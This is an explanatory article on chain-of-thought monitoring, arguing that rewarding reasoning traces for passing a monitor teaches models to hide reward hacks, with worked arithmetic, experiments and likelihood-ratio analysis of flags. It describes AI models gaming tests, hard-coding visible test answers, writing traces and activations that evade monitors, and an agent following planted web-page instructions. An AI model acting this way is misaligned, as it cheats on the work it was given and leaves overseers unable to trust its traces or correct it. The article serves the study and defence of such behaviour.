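# Why training against chain-of-thought monitors makes them less useful for safety, and what to do with their flags instead

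## What a chain-of-thought monitor reads and why it can be informative

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a way of overseeing a reasoning model by reading its chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers or acts, and that writing is its chain of thought, or trace. A trace tends to look like rough notes, with half-finished calculations, false starts and remarks about what the task seems to require. A monitor is a program, usually another language model, that reads traces and flags the suspicious ones. The operator then decides whether to block the response, substitute a safer action, or have a person look at the run.

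AI companies, third-party organisations and governments already run AI monitors during training, evaluation and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Monitors can review an agent's actions, its trace, or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). Reading the trace can matter a good deal in practice, as in the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face, which Davies and Bearman cite in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). OpenAI has said that its trace monitor would probably have caught the agents, but the monitor was not running.

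### A shortcut that only the trace gives away

Reasoning models learn many of their behaviors through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (a program or another model) gives each attempt a numerical score called the reward, and training makes the kinds of attempts that score highly more likely. For coding tasks, the grader may run tests on the finished code. This is an output reward, which means it depends only on the answer and not on anything the model wrote before it.

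Tests only approximate what the developer wants, so a model can sometimes pass them without doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes a small environment built to allow it. The prompt reveals two test cases, and code that passes only those two earns a high reward. A separate "true reward" includes a third test to check whether the solution is real. The monitor is a small language model that reads the prompt and the trace and decides between "true solution" and "hack".

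Suppose the task in such a setting is to write a function that returns the median of a list, and both visible tests use lists of odd length. The model submits code that sorts the list and returns the middle element, which passes both tests. The third test uses four numbers, and the code fails it by returning the third smallest instead of the average of the middle two. A reviewer who sees only the code can't tell whether the model took a deliberate shortcut, because many programmers have made the same mistake by accident. If the trace contains the line "both tests have odd length, so I can skip the even case and still pass", the reviewer has strong evidence that the shortcut was deliberate.

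The example is invented, but real traces can be just as blunt. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives the examples "Let's hack", "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". An agent might write the last of these after falling for instructions that someone planted on a web page.

### Why a trace that nobody grades can hold such lines

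The paper by Korbak and colleagues is the usual reference for chain-of-thought monitoring. It was written by about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and several non-profits and universities, and its endorsers include Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. They consider monitoring promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. They want developers to use it alongside other safety methods, measure how well it works on each model, publish the results and weigh them when deciding what to train and release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a similar position in its *Issue Brief* (2026), which treats the trace as one of several layers of defence.

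Their central argument concerns what the reward touches. Write x for the prompt, z for the trace and y for the answer. The model produces z from x, then y from x and z, and the grader computes R(x, y), in which z does not appear. The standard method of training on such a reward moves the model's parameters in the direction

E[ R(x, y) · ( ∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(y | x, z) ) ]

where π is the probability the model gives to a text, ∇ log π is the change in parameters that would raise it, and E is an average over many attempts. The trace does change under this training, because z appears in the first term. But its weight there is the reward of the answer. Two traces that end in the same median function get the same weight, whether or not one of them contains the line about skipping the even case.

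Korbak and colleagues call the trace a latent variable, an intermediate quantity like the activations (the numbers that pass between a network's layers). Training shapes the trace only according to how well it helps the model reach a well-rewarded answer, so it can contain things that would lose reward if they appeared in the answer, including intent to misbehave. This doesn't hold when a user asks an ordinary chat model to think step by step, because those steps are part of the output, which developers have trained to look helpful and harmless.

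The argument shows only that an output reward doesn't push incriminating lines out of the trace, not that those lines will appear in the first place. It also depends on the trace actually being ungraded. Once a monitor's verdict enters R, the equality between the two median traces no longer holds. Pressure can also reach the trace by less obvious routes.

Some measurements suggest that traces contain a lot of information that answers omit. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies open-weight reasoning models that were given misleading hints. A monitor reading only the answers would miss 55.4% of the cases in which the trace acknowledged the hint's influence, and over 90% for two of the models, Step-3.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B (truncated outputs explain a modest part of the figure for Step-3.5-Flash). But in 11.8% of the cases where a hint had swayed the model, neither the trace nor the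 answer acknowledged it.

### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect that a model will write down something incriminating, and one is much stronger than the other.

One reason a chain of thought can be informative is that models need to write out some of their reasoning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that produce each token (a word or piece of a word) by passing information upward through a fixed stack of layers. Information can't flow back down within that pass, so a model can use a late result in further early-layer work only by writing it out as text and reading it in again. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to go through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues also claim that people can by default understand what is written there, because models pick up a strong habit of using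 words the way people do from their initial training. The architecture guarantees only that the information is present. Its readability is an observation about current models, and a model could in principle use ordinary words with private meanings.

METR tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave each of three models maths questions the model had failed in all ten attempts, along with a clue to the answer, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. Some of the 131 clues were trivial to read and others took several steps of working. Among 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without a reasoning trace, METR found three where the trace plausibly contained neither the working nor any mention of the clue. This is strong support, but METR had to write a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably,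 and thought the prompt might have made them mention the clues more often.

The necessity argument has a gap, however, because a model can need a trace to do the task without needing it for the thing the monitor is looking for. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) studied hard medical diagnoses that the model had less than a 1% chance of getting right without a trace, in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They varied one attribute of the patient and compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis. If it does so 50% of the time with the attribute and 40% without, the attribute influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers in the first condition. Calculated this way, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%, yet the traces almost never mentioned either. The model needed the trace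 for other parts of the diagnosis, but these attributes could influence the answer without being written down.

A model can tilt toward one diagnosis without planning, but sabotage that has to evade detection over many steps probably requires it. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to become monitorable again when the behaviour itself requires a long enough run of consecutive reasoning, though this remains a hypothesis. When running a monitor, it is useful to ask whether each kind of misbehaviour itself requires written reasoning.

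The median shortcut almost certainly doesn't need written reasoning, since a model can silently notice that two short lists have odd length. If the telltale line appears, it is because of propensity, the position paper's other ground, which is that models tend to think aloud even when they don't need to. The evidence on how strong this tendency is is mixed. METR's detector, described below, caught about 99% of clue use even where the clue was trivial. But Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* reports that models trained in environments that allowed reward hacks learned to hack but in most cases almost never put this into words. A commenter on the paper objected that those hacks took so little reasoning that the result doesn't rule out models revealing more on harder tasks. That seems right, but it is limited comfort to an operator watching for gamed tests, since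 gaming many tests may take just as little reasoning.

Reasoning that a model writes out only by propensity is also much easier to train away than reasoning it needs. Deleting "I can skip the even case" from the trace changes neither the code nor the output reward. Even weak pressure can then remove the line, and Korbak and colleagues mention two examples: a penalty on the length of the trace, and a model's awareness that someone is monitoring it. Deleting a step the model needs makes the answer wrong and loses the reward. To remove that step, the pressure has to outweigh the lost reward, or training has to arrive at other wording that still lets the model work out the answer.

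Korbak and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of the success of trace monitoring so far rests on necessity and how much on propensity. The proportions will also change. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented leading models' poor control over their traces as a reassuring limitation. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracked both that control and the ability to reason without a trace, and concluded that models' traces will become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

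### What it means for a trace to be informative

Someone running a monitor mostly needs monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict some property of the model's behaviour from the trace, such as whether its code games the tests. Monitorability always depends on the property and the monitor. It differs from faithfulness, which people often ask about and which is how far the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer.

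A hypothetical trace from METR shows that a false explanation can still be informative. The clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In the trace, the model recounts a dream in which it was supposed to multiply 8 by 2, continues with the original problem for a while, then wonders what 16 plus 7 might be and answers 23. The trace gives a false account of where the answer came from, but it is excellent evidence that the model used the clue.

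Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, looked for real cases where a trace is faithful but hard to monitor, and the reverse. In one study, a model analysed code for security flaws. Suppressing the internal signal that went with its stated finding of a flaw changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random signals. This suggests that the stated reasoning had some connection to the computation, though the effect was statistically borderline. A jury of three language models graded the analyses correctly only 42% of the time, even with the code, the trace, the answer and the reference answer, when always giving the most common grade would have scored 53%. This is a useful warning that a weak monitor can fail even when it has all the relevant material. In a study of hints from an authority, a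 monitor correctly picked out the answers that had changed, though seven analyses of the model's internals did not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. However, a rule that looked only at the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the trace may have contributed nothing.

Recall is the share of bad runs that a monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Judging a monitor requires both figures, because flagging everything gives perfect recall and flagging nothing gives no false alarms. METR built a detector and gave it the question, the trace and the answer but not the clue. It reached a recall of 99.3% with a false-alarm rate of 3.8%. Those are very good figures, but most of the flags can still be mistaken when bad runs are rare. If 100 runs in 10,000 are bad, the detector flags about 99 of them and about 376 harmless ones, so only about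 one flag in five is correct.

### Reading a clean trace

Recall and the false-alarm rate also determine how strongly the absence of a flag suggests that a run was fine. At METR's rates, the absence of a flag divides the odds that the run was bad by about 137. If recall fell to 50% and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, it would divide them by less than two. Operators seldom know their monitor's actual recall, because measuring it requires runs already known to be bad, and the misbehaviour that matters most may look nothing like those runs.

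Korbak and colleagues warn that when a model has no need to think aloud, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but does not by itself give strong evidence of safety. The harmful part of the reasoning may have taken place in the activations, leaving a trace that is harmless and accurate but incomplete. They note that even on hard tasks, the trace might contain only the innocent part of the work. According to Davies and Bearman, monitoring is worth relying on only if the model needs its trace for complex reasoning, the text is readable and reflects the actual computation, the monitor catches the harm, and reading the trace improves on reading the actions alone. A monitor can raise no flags even when one of these conditions fails.

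OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its trace. It also reported that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and counted this as evidence that the model was better aligned. That may well be true, and other alignment tests also suggested it. But insofar as those flags came from reading traces, a less revealing trace would also have lowered the number, so we can't tell from the count alone how much of the drop came from better behaviour.

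## What training does to a trace that is rewarded for passing the monitor

Developers can make traces less revealing without meaning to, most directly by adding the monitor's verdict to the reward. If training subtracts some reward each time the monitor catches the model gaming its tests, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the hack or by leaving it out of the trace, and both can earn the same reward.

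### Four kinds of run

Keeping x for the prompt, z for the trace and y for the answer, the reward becomes

R(x, y, z) = R_output(x, y) + R_trace(x, z)

where R_trace is −λ if the monitor flags the trace and 0 otherwise, so λ is the size of the penalty. Take the median function again, with its two visible tests on lists of odd length. Four kinds of run matter here:

- Honest success: the code handles lists of any length and passes both tests.
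- Honest failure: the model attempts a real solution, but the code fails a test.
- Admitted hack: the code skips the even case, and the trace contains the line about skipping it.
- Silent hack: the code is the same, but the trace has no such line.

Many experiments on this question use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts each prompt several times and training compares the attempts. *NGRPO* (2025) describes the calculation, which subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

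Suppose the model produces one run of each kind, passing the visible tests earns 1, and the penalty is also 1.

| Run | Output reward | Trace reward | Total | Distance from the mean, no penalty | Distance from the mean, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |
| Honest failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Admitted hack | 1 | −1 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| Silent hack | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.5 |

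The totals are 1, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5. Training therefore reinforces the silent hack exactly as much as the honest success, and discourages the admitted hack exactly as much as the honest failure. The penalty has also made matters worse in one respect. Without it, the silent hack was only 0.25 above the mean, because the admitted hack was pulling the mean up. Penalising the admitted hack doubles that distance. (After dividing by the standard deviation, the push goes from about 0.58 to 1.)

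A larger penalty doesn't break the tie between the silent hack and the honest success. With λ = 2, the totals are 1, 0, −1 and 1. The silent hack and the honest success get the same value for both terms of the reward because each has code that passes the visible tests and a trace that passes the monitor.

When silent hacks and honest successes earn the same reward, training reinforces both, but how much each gains depends on how often it occurs. On a hard task, perhaps 1% of runs are honest successes, 5% are silent hacks, and the other 94% are admitted hacks and honest failures, which all score 0. Five out of every six rewarded runs are then silent hacks. If the model makes 16 attempts per prompt, about 48% of groups contain a silent hack and no honest success, and only 7% contain an honest success and no silent hack. Another 8% contain both, and in the remaining 37% every attempt scores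 0, so the model doesn't change. In the simplest model of training, where one adjustable number sets how often each kind of run occurs, the number for silent hacks initially rises five times as fast as the one for honest successes, so the gap widens. A real network shares its parameters between all four kinds of run, so this is only a guide to the direction of change.

Some hacking traces happen to mention the hack and others don't, and training makes the second kind more common even if the model has no intention of hiding anything. This argument assumes that the monitor catches every hack the trace mentions and none that it doesn't. In practice, traces contain hints of varying strength and monitors catch some of them, so training favors whichever hacking traces the monitor is least likely to flag.

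### How much any monitor can learn from the trace

A better monitor can help only if the trace still contains something for it to find. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* makes this condition precise. The paper uses X for the prompt, Z for the trace, O for the output and Y for the property the operator cares about, such as whether the code games its tests. (This Y is not the answer y from the formula above.) Y depends only on X and O.

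Now compare two ideal monitors, both of which know all the relevant probabilities and always give the likelier verdict. One reads only the prompt, and the other reads the prompt and the trace. The uplift is the second monitor's accuracy minus the first's, and it satisfies

0 ≤ uplift ≤ √(2 · I(Y; Z | X))

where I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information, or how much the trace reduces uncertainty about Y once the prompt is known. Its unit here is the nat, and learning the result of a fair coin toss gives about 0.69 nats.

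The lower bound holds because an ideal monitor can always ignore the trace. The upper bound holds because an ideal monitor's accuracy is the average probability of its likelier verdict. The trace can raise that accuracy only by shifting the probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits how far a given amount of information can shift them. At 0.02 nats of information the uplift is at most 20 percentage points, and at 0.005 nats it is at most 10. The bound is mainly useful when the trace carries little information, because the formula can give a limit above 100% for a trace that fully reveals whether a run is a hack. If training makes the traces of hacks indistinguishable from those of honest runs, the information falls to zero and no monitor can do better by reading the trace.

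The paper also considers I(O; Z | X), the information the trace carries about the output as a whole, which splits into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

Neither part can be negative, so a trace that contains no information about the output contains none about the property either. Monitoring therefore requires information about the output, but that isn't enough, because all of it may be in the second part. For example, a reader who sees a plan to use Python's built-in sort and name a variable "mid" learns a good deal about the code but nothing about whether it handles lists of even length. The medical diagnoses in Bürger and colleagues' paper seem to be a real case of this, since the model needed its trace but the trace didn't show the influence of the patient's sex.

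A trace can still be useful when reading it doesn't improve a monitor's accuracy. Suppose that 60 of 100 runs on some prompt are hacks and the model admits 15 of them in its trace. A monitor that reads only the prompt should always answer "hack", which is right 60% of the time. An ideal monitor that also reads the trace should give the same answers, because 45 of the 85 runs with no admission are hacks too. The uplift in accuracy is therefore zero, but the trace lets the monitor identify 15 runs as certain hacks, which any operator would want to know.

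An ideal monitor in effect predicts which outputs could follow from the trace, then judges whether they have the property. A real monitor only approximates both steps. The error in its prediction is the information gap, and the error in its judgement is the elicitation error. The loss of accuracy is at most √(2ε), where ε is no larger than the sum of the two errors. Li and colleagues' jury graded security analyses badly despite having the code and the reference answer, presumably because of elicitation error. According to the paper, elicitation error will probably dominate for current models, and a more capable monitor or a better prompt can reduce it. Using the model as its own monitor removes the information gap, because the probabilities it uses to predict the output are the ones that generate it.

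Rewarding traces for passing the monitor can reduce the number of flags in two ways. The model may learn to write traces that exploit the monitor's errors, in which case a better monitor could still catch the hacks. Or the traces may no longer contain evidence of the hacks, in which case even a better monitor couldn't catch them by reading the traces.

### What happened when researchers tried it

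The best-known experiment is by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) summarises it as showing that penalising traces based on a monitor's verdict can suppress the visible evidence of a behaviour faster than the behaviour itself. More recent work on open-weight models shows in more detail how this happens.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* reports training runs in several environments, starting with the Python problems that have two visible tests and a held-out third. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, served as both the model in training and the monitor. The team first fine-tuned it briefly on code that games the tests, so that it would try both honest solutions and hacks, and then ran 1,500 steps of GRPO with 16 attempts per prompt. Passing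 the visible tests earned 1. The monitor added 1 if it flagged no hack and subtracted 1 if it flagged one. A hack that the trace admitted to therefore earned 0, an honest failure earned 1, and an honest success or a hack that the trace didn't mention earned 2.

In the mathematics environment, the grader accepted either the correct answer or any negative number. The team kept only hard problems, which an 8-billion-parameter model had solved less than a tenth of the time, and hinted in the instructions that negative answers would earn more. In a third environment, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B translated mathematical statements into Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. The grader checked only that the translation compiled, so a trivially true statement would pass. Another language model judged whether each translation was faithful.

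The table shows averages over the last 100 steps. For comparison, the final column shows the accuracy of a monitor that never flags anything, which equals the share of runs that aren't hacks.

| Environment | Reward | Hacks | Genuine successes | Monitor accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Output only | 95.7% | 3.3% | 92.5% | 4.3% |
| Python | Output and trace | 72.0% | 25.4% | 28.5% | 28.0% |
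| Mathematics | Output only | 99.1% | 0.6% | 31.9% | 0.9% |
| Mathematics | Output and trace | 96.9% | 1.4% | 6.4% | 3.1% |
| Lean | Output only | 85.1% | 13.6% | 16.0% | 14.9% |
| Lean | Output and trace | 98.4% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

In the Python environment, the trace reward left the monitor about as accurate as one that never flags. Hacking fell from 96% to 72% of runs, but many more hacks went undetected. With the output reward alone, the monitor misjudged 7.5 runs in every 100, so it missed at most 7.5 hacks. With the trace reward, it misjudged roughly 72 in every 100. At most 28 of those could be false alarms, because only 28 runs had no hack, so the monitor missed at least 44 hacks.

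The true figure is probably higher. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the same problems in the same way and selected a version that often hacked without saying so. The monitor caught 1.4% of that version's hacks.

The mathematics figures imply that recall fell from about 32% to between 3% and 7%. Recall was already poor without a trace reward, so something else had made those traces less informative. The Lean results were the worst of the three, since the trace reward made the monitor ineffective and also increased hacking, while genuine successes nearly vanished. Repeating the experiment with Gemma-4-12B gave much the same result, with 98% hacking and 2% monitor accuracy, compared with 83% and 17% in the original experiment.

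The pattern also held on the Python problems for a smaller Qwen model, for SmolLM3-3B and for a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Replacing the Qwen monitor with a Llama one didn't change it. But all of these models are small, and the team had made the hacks easy to find, through fine-tuning in one case and hints in another. The experiments are good evidence about what a trace reward does once a model has found a hack, but they can't show how often models find hacks in a developer's own training.

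The Python model went back to hacking even though the same model reached 78% genuine success when the team rewarded it for passing all three tests. A likely reason is that hacking is more reliable. Code written to fit two known tests almost always passes them, whereas an honest attempt sometimes fails, so silent hacking can keep a small advantage even where the model is competent.

### Where the information went

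It is harder to tell whether the information had left these traces or the monitor was missing it. The team estimated I(O; Z | X) throughout training and reported that it fell further with the trace reward in all three environments. The final figures show this only for mathematics, where the estimate was −0.160 nats with the trace reward and −0.116 without it. (Mutual information can't be negative, but the method estimates a lower bound, which can be.) The final estimates were slightly higher with the trace reward for both Python (0.004 versus 0.002) and Lean (0.023 versus 0.019). During the Python runs with a trace reward, the estimate and the monitor's accuracy fell together, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This suggests that the information was leaving the traces, but the estimate covers everything about the output, not the hack in particular.

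*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reproduces the effect on open models in two environments. One uses the same collection of Python problems and lets the model earn the reward honestly. The other, called Largest Island, rewards only hacking and is therefore the extreme case of the rarity argument. In both, rewarding the model for both the task and passing the monitor can produce harmless-looking traces while the misbehaviour continues. The researchers then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. When applied to activations from the positions where the model was writing its trace, the probes kept a high recall on hacks even after the text had stopped alerting the monitor. The model still represented the hack internally, so the training had changed its trace far more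 than its internal computation.

Monitoring the model's activations with probes, instead of monitoring its text, may well work as long as nobody trains against the probes. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) put probes in the reward, and the model learned to evade them too.

Switching to a different monitor after training may not restore the lost ability to detect bad behaviour. A result from Wong and colleagues suggests this, although their monitors read only outputs because they trained Qwen3-4B to answer without a trace. After training against one language-model judge, that judge's accuracy had dropped by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges that weren't used in the reward had dropped by between 30% and 34%. They caution that this might be an artefact of using judges that were too weak. Training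 against a monitor can also make it less useful on other tasks. In *Learned chain of thought obfuscation generalises to unseen tasks*, small Qwen3 models trained against a trace monitor kept hacking in tasks they hadn't trained on, and the monitor again flagged almost nothing.

A model that needs its trace for the task has less room to change it, as the necessity argument predicts. The information-theory team tested this with simple equations, rewarding the model for a correct answer and also for a trace that led the monitor to expect a wrong one. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to mislead the monitor almost every time, but its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 60% because it stopped writing out some of the steps it needed. The 7-billion-parameter version misled the monitor almost completely without the same loss of accuracy. When the team told the monitor to accept traces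 that only seemed incomplete, so that leaving out steps no longer reliably misled it, the larger model took much longer but still fooled it in 90% of cases. Two model sizes on one toy task don't establish a trend, but these results give some reason to doubt that necessity will protect the trace of a more capable model.

### When the penalty does reduce misbehaviour

One could fairly argue that the penalty was partly working. In the Python environment, it cut hacking by about a quarter and raised genuine successes from 3% to 25%. For roughly the first 400 steps, the model was learning to hack less. If the aim is a better-behaved model, losing some of the monitor's accuracy might be acceptable.

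The best support for this objection comes from one variant of the mathematics experiment. The team replaced the monitor with a Llama model and adjusted its instructions using 1,000 saved runs, which cut its false-alarm rate from 53.1% to 13.4%. The new instructions also described the exploit. In two of three training runs, hacking then stayed low, and the trained model gave correct answers about as often as when trained on the true reward. In the third, nearly every answer was a hack and the monitor's accuracy collapsed. The two successful runs were an improvement, but they relied on knowing the exploit in advance, and an operator who knows that much could often fix the grader instead.

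Research on monitors that read activations is similarly mixed. Cundy and Gleave (2025) concluded in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* that training with lie detectors can be viable under specific conditions. They doubted that this would carry over to much larger models, partly because their method penalised the model for drifting from its starting point, a penalty that developers of reasoning models use less and less. Zhou and Tao report that Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) also obtained honest models only when both the detector's penalty and the drift penalty were high enough.

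A little algebra shows what these outcomes might depend on. Suppose a hack always passes the output grader and earns 1, while an honest attempt passes with probability s. The monitor has recall r and false-alarm rate f. On average, hacking earns 1 − λr and an honest attempt earns s − λf, so hacking pays whenever

1 − s > λ(r − f)

The left side is the output reward gained by hacking, and the right side is the extra penalty for hacking. Wong and colleagues made this comparison for a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, with a penalty as large as the reward for passing the tests. The model was solving about 35% of problems honestly when hacking usually emerged. At that rate, honest attempts earned 1.25 on average in the paper's units, compared with 0.8 for hacking. By the inequality, hacking would earn more reward than honest attempts once s dropped below 20%, about the model's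 success rate at the start of training.

However, each silent hack that training reinforces lowers r, the monitor's recall. Once r has fallen to the level of f, the right side is zero, and hacking has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt for any model that sometimes fails honestly. This would explain why a penalty can help for a few hundred steps and then stop helping. The results from simulated monitors support this explanation. Their errors were random, so the model could not lower r, and at 70% and 90% accuracy they did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate before training. A monitor's accuracy on saved runs seems to matter less than whether its mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn.

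The left side of the inequality also matters. Without a monitor, all of Wong and colleagues' training runs on hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on easier ones. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) distinguish trace rewards that agree with the output reward, are unrelated to it or conflict with it. According to Zhou and Tao, conflict can preserve the unwanted behaviour while suppressing any discussion of it. A penalty on admitted hacks clearly conflicts with an output reward that hacks can satisfy.

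Wong and colleagues found that the model still learned to hack when penalties were weak or infrequent. Stronger penalties suppressed the hacking but carried a greater risk of teaching the model to evade the monitor, and in the harshest setting, 40% of training runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. In two other environments, with better judges, lower thresholds and easier problems, the penalties removed most of the hacking. But the monitors read only outputs, so the experiments did not test how penalties affect a monitored trace. Korbak and colleagues list as an open question how much training pressure on traces is tolerable, and what kind.

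The operator also can't rely on the monitor to tell which way a particular training run has gone. Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B on Python problems with one visible test, penalising traces in which the model settled on its final answer early, as it tends to when it writes code just to fit the test. They trained three models with each of two versions of the penalty, varying only the random seed among the three. The median score on the penalised measure ended at zero for all six models, but three of them were gaming the test in 9% to 16% of their attempts and the other three in 88% to 94%. Zhou and Tao could tell the two groups apart only by running the code on tests not used in training.

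## Why a noisy trace can be worth more than a clean-looking one

Training against a monitor can leave a model with traces that look better than the ones an operator would want. Anwar and colleagues print several examples from the Qwen model that they trained to hack without saying so. In one run that the monitor didn't flag, the task was to compute the nth tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid n layers high. The trace gives only the correct formula, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, but the code never uses it. The code returns 35 when n is 5 and 56 when n is 6, which are the two visible tests, and does nothing for any other n.

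The team later repaired the model by rewarding more informative traces. One trace from a repaired version, for a task converting decimal numbers to binary, starts with a plan to return stored answers for 8 and 18 (again the visible tests). It then includes the option of using a general algorithm for other inputs, and ends with a decision to hard-code the two answers because the code only has to pass those tests. The monitor flagged this trace, which is more muddled than a formula but shows a reader what the code does.

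### How little a trace's appearance reveals

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* uses a language model to grade traces from 0 to 4 for legibility (how easily an unaided person could follow them) and coverage (how fully they laid out what was needed to reach the answer). In the Python environment, legibility was 4 both with and without the trace reward, while coverage was higher with it, at 1.67 compared with 0.81. These two scores suggest that the trace reward improved the traces, but the monitor missed far more of the hacks when the reward was used.

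Untidy passages can also matter more than they seem to. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) measured the importance of each step in a trace by restarting the model 50 times from each point and counting how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the trace contained two remarks about possible errors that look equally dispensable. The first, about the problem setup, changed nothing. The second, about the coordinates of point A, led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

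In correct responses from the smallest model studied, steps that dealt with uncertainty were among the most likely to affect the answer. Editing out hesitation to make a trace cleaner would therefore tend to remove some of the steps the answer depended on. The experiment measured only the steps' effect on the answer, so it doesn't show that they would help a monitor catch misbehaviour.

### The likelihood ratio of a flag

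A monitor that flags 30% of bad runs and 30% of harmless ones is useless, and so is one that flags 1% of each. What makes a flag informative is the difference between the two rates, which the likelihood ratio measures:

likelihood ratio of a flag = recall / false-alarm rate

likelihood ratio of no flag = (1 − recall) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

Bayes' rule then gives the effect on the odds that a run is bad:

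odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The odds of something with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a 2% chance has odds of 1 to 49. A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds that a run is bad, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged.

Doctors use the same calculation for diagnostic tests. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2019), in *The likelihood ratio and its graphical representation*, describe a blood-sugar test that detects 60% of people with diabetes and gives a positive result for 5% of people without it. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is therefore 12. If 10% of the people tested have diabetes, a positive result raises the probability to 57%, and a negative one lowers it to about 5%. A positive result is strong evidence even though the test misses 40% of people with diabetes. As a rough guide, Kallner (2018), in *Bayes' theorem,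 the ROC diagram and reference values*, notes that doctors commonly consider only tests with a ratio of 3 or more for a positive diagnosis.

### Three versions of one coding model

Anwar and colleagues measured both rates for the evading model and for two kinds of repair. One repair put no constraint on how the model's behaviour could change, while the other discouraged changes to the code it would write after a given trace. The same monitor read every version's traces without seeing the code.

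The last two columns below assume that 2% of runs are hacks.

| Version | Recall | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag | Likelihood ratio of no flag | Chance of a hack after a flag | Chance of a hack after no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evading | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.48 | 1.02 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Repaired without the constraint | 54.5% | 20.1% | 2.7 | 0.57 | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Repaired with the constraint | 37.4% | 3.9% | 9.6 | 0.65 | 16% | 1.3% |

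It is safer to treat a flag on the evading model as almost no evidence for or against a hack. The monitor flagged 9 of 663 hacks and 3 of 105 other runs, which gives the ratio of 0.48. Taken at face value, that ratio makes a flag slight evidence of innocence, since 100 flagged runs would contain about one hack and 100 runs picked at random would contain two. But with two fewer false alarms the ratio would have been above 1, and a rough 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 1.7.

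The absence of a flag is no more useful. Of the evading model's 768 runs, 663 were hacks, but the monitor flagged only 12 runs, so someone who saw only the flags might think the model rarely hacked. An unflagged run had an 86% chance of being a hack, the same as a run picked at random.

The version repaired without the constraint has by far the most false alarms, about seven times the evading model's rate, but its monitor is still much more useful. A flag raises the chance of a hack from 2% to 5.2%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 1.1%. Its likelihood ratio of 2.7 would fall just short of the medical yardstick but is far better than a ratio that can't be distinguished from 1.

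### How much information the flags carry

The likelihood ratios treat flagged and unflagged runs separately. Mutual information combines them, by averaging how much the monitor's verdict reduces uncertainty about whether a run is a hack. If F is the verdict (flag or no flag) and Y is whether the run is a hack, then

I(F; Y) = Σ P(f, y) · ln[ P(f | y) / P(f) ]

where the sum runs over the four combinations of verdict and outcome. For the version repaired with the constraint, the monitor flags 0.02 × 37.4% + 0.98 × 3.9%, or 4.57%, of all runs, and the sum comes to 0.011 nats. It comes to 0.0056 nats without the constraint and to 0.0001 nats for the evading model.

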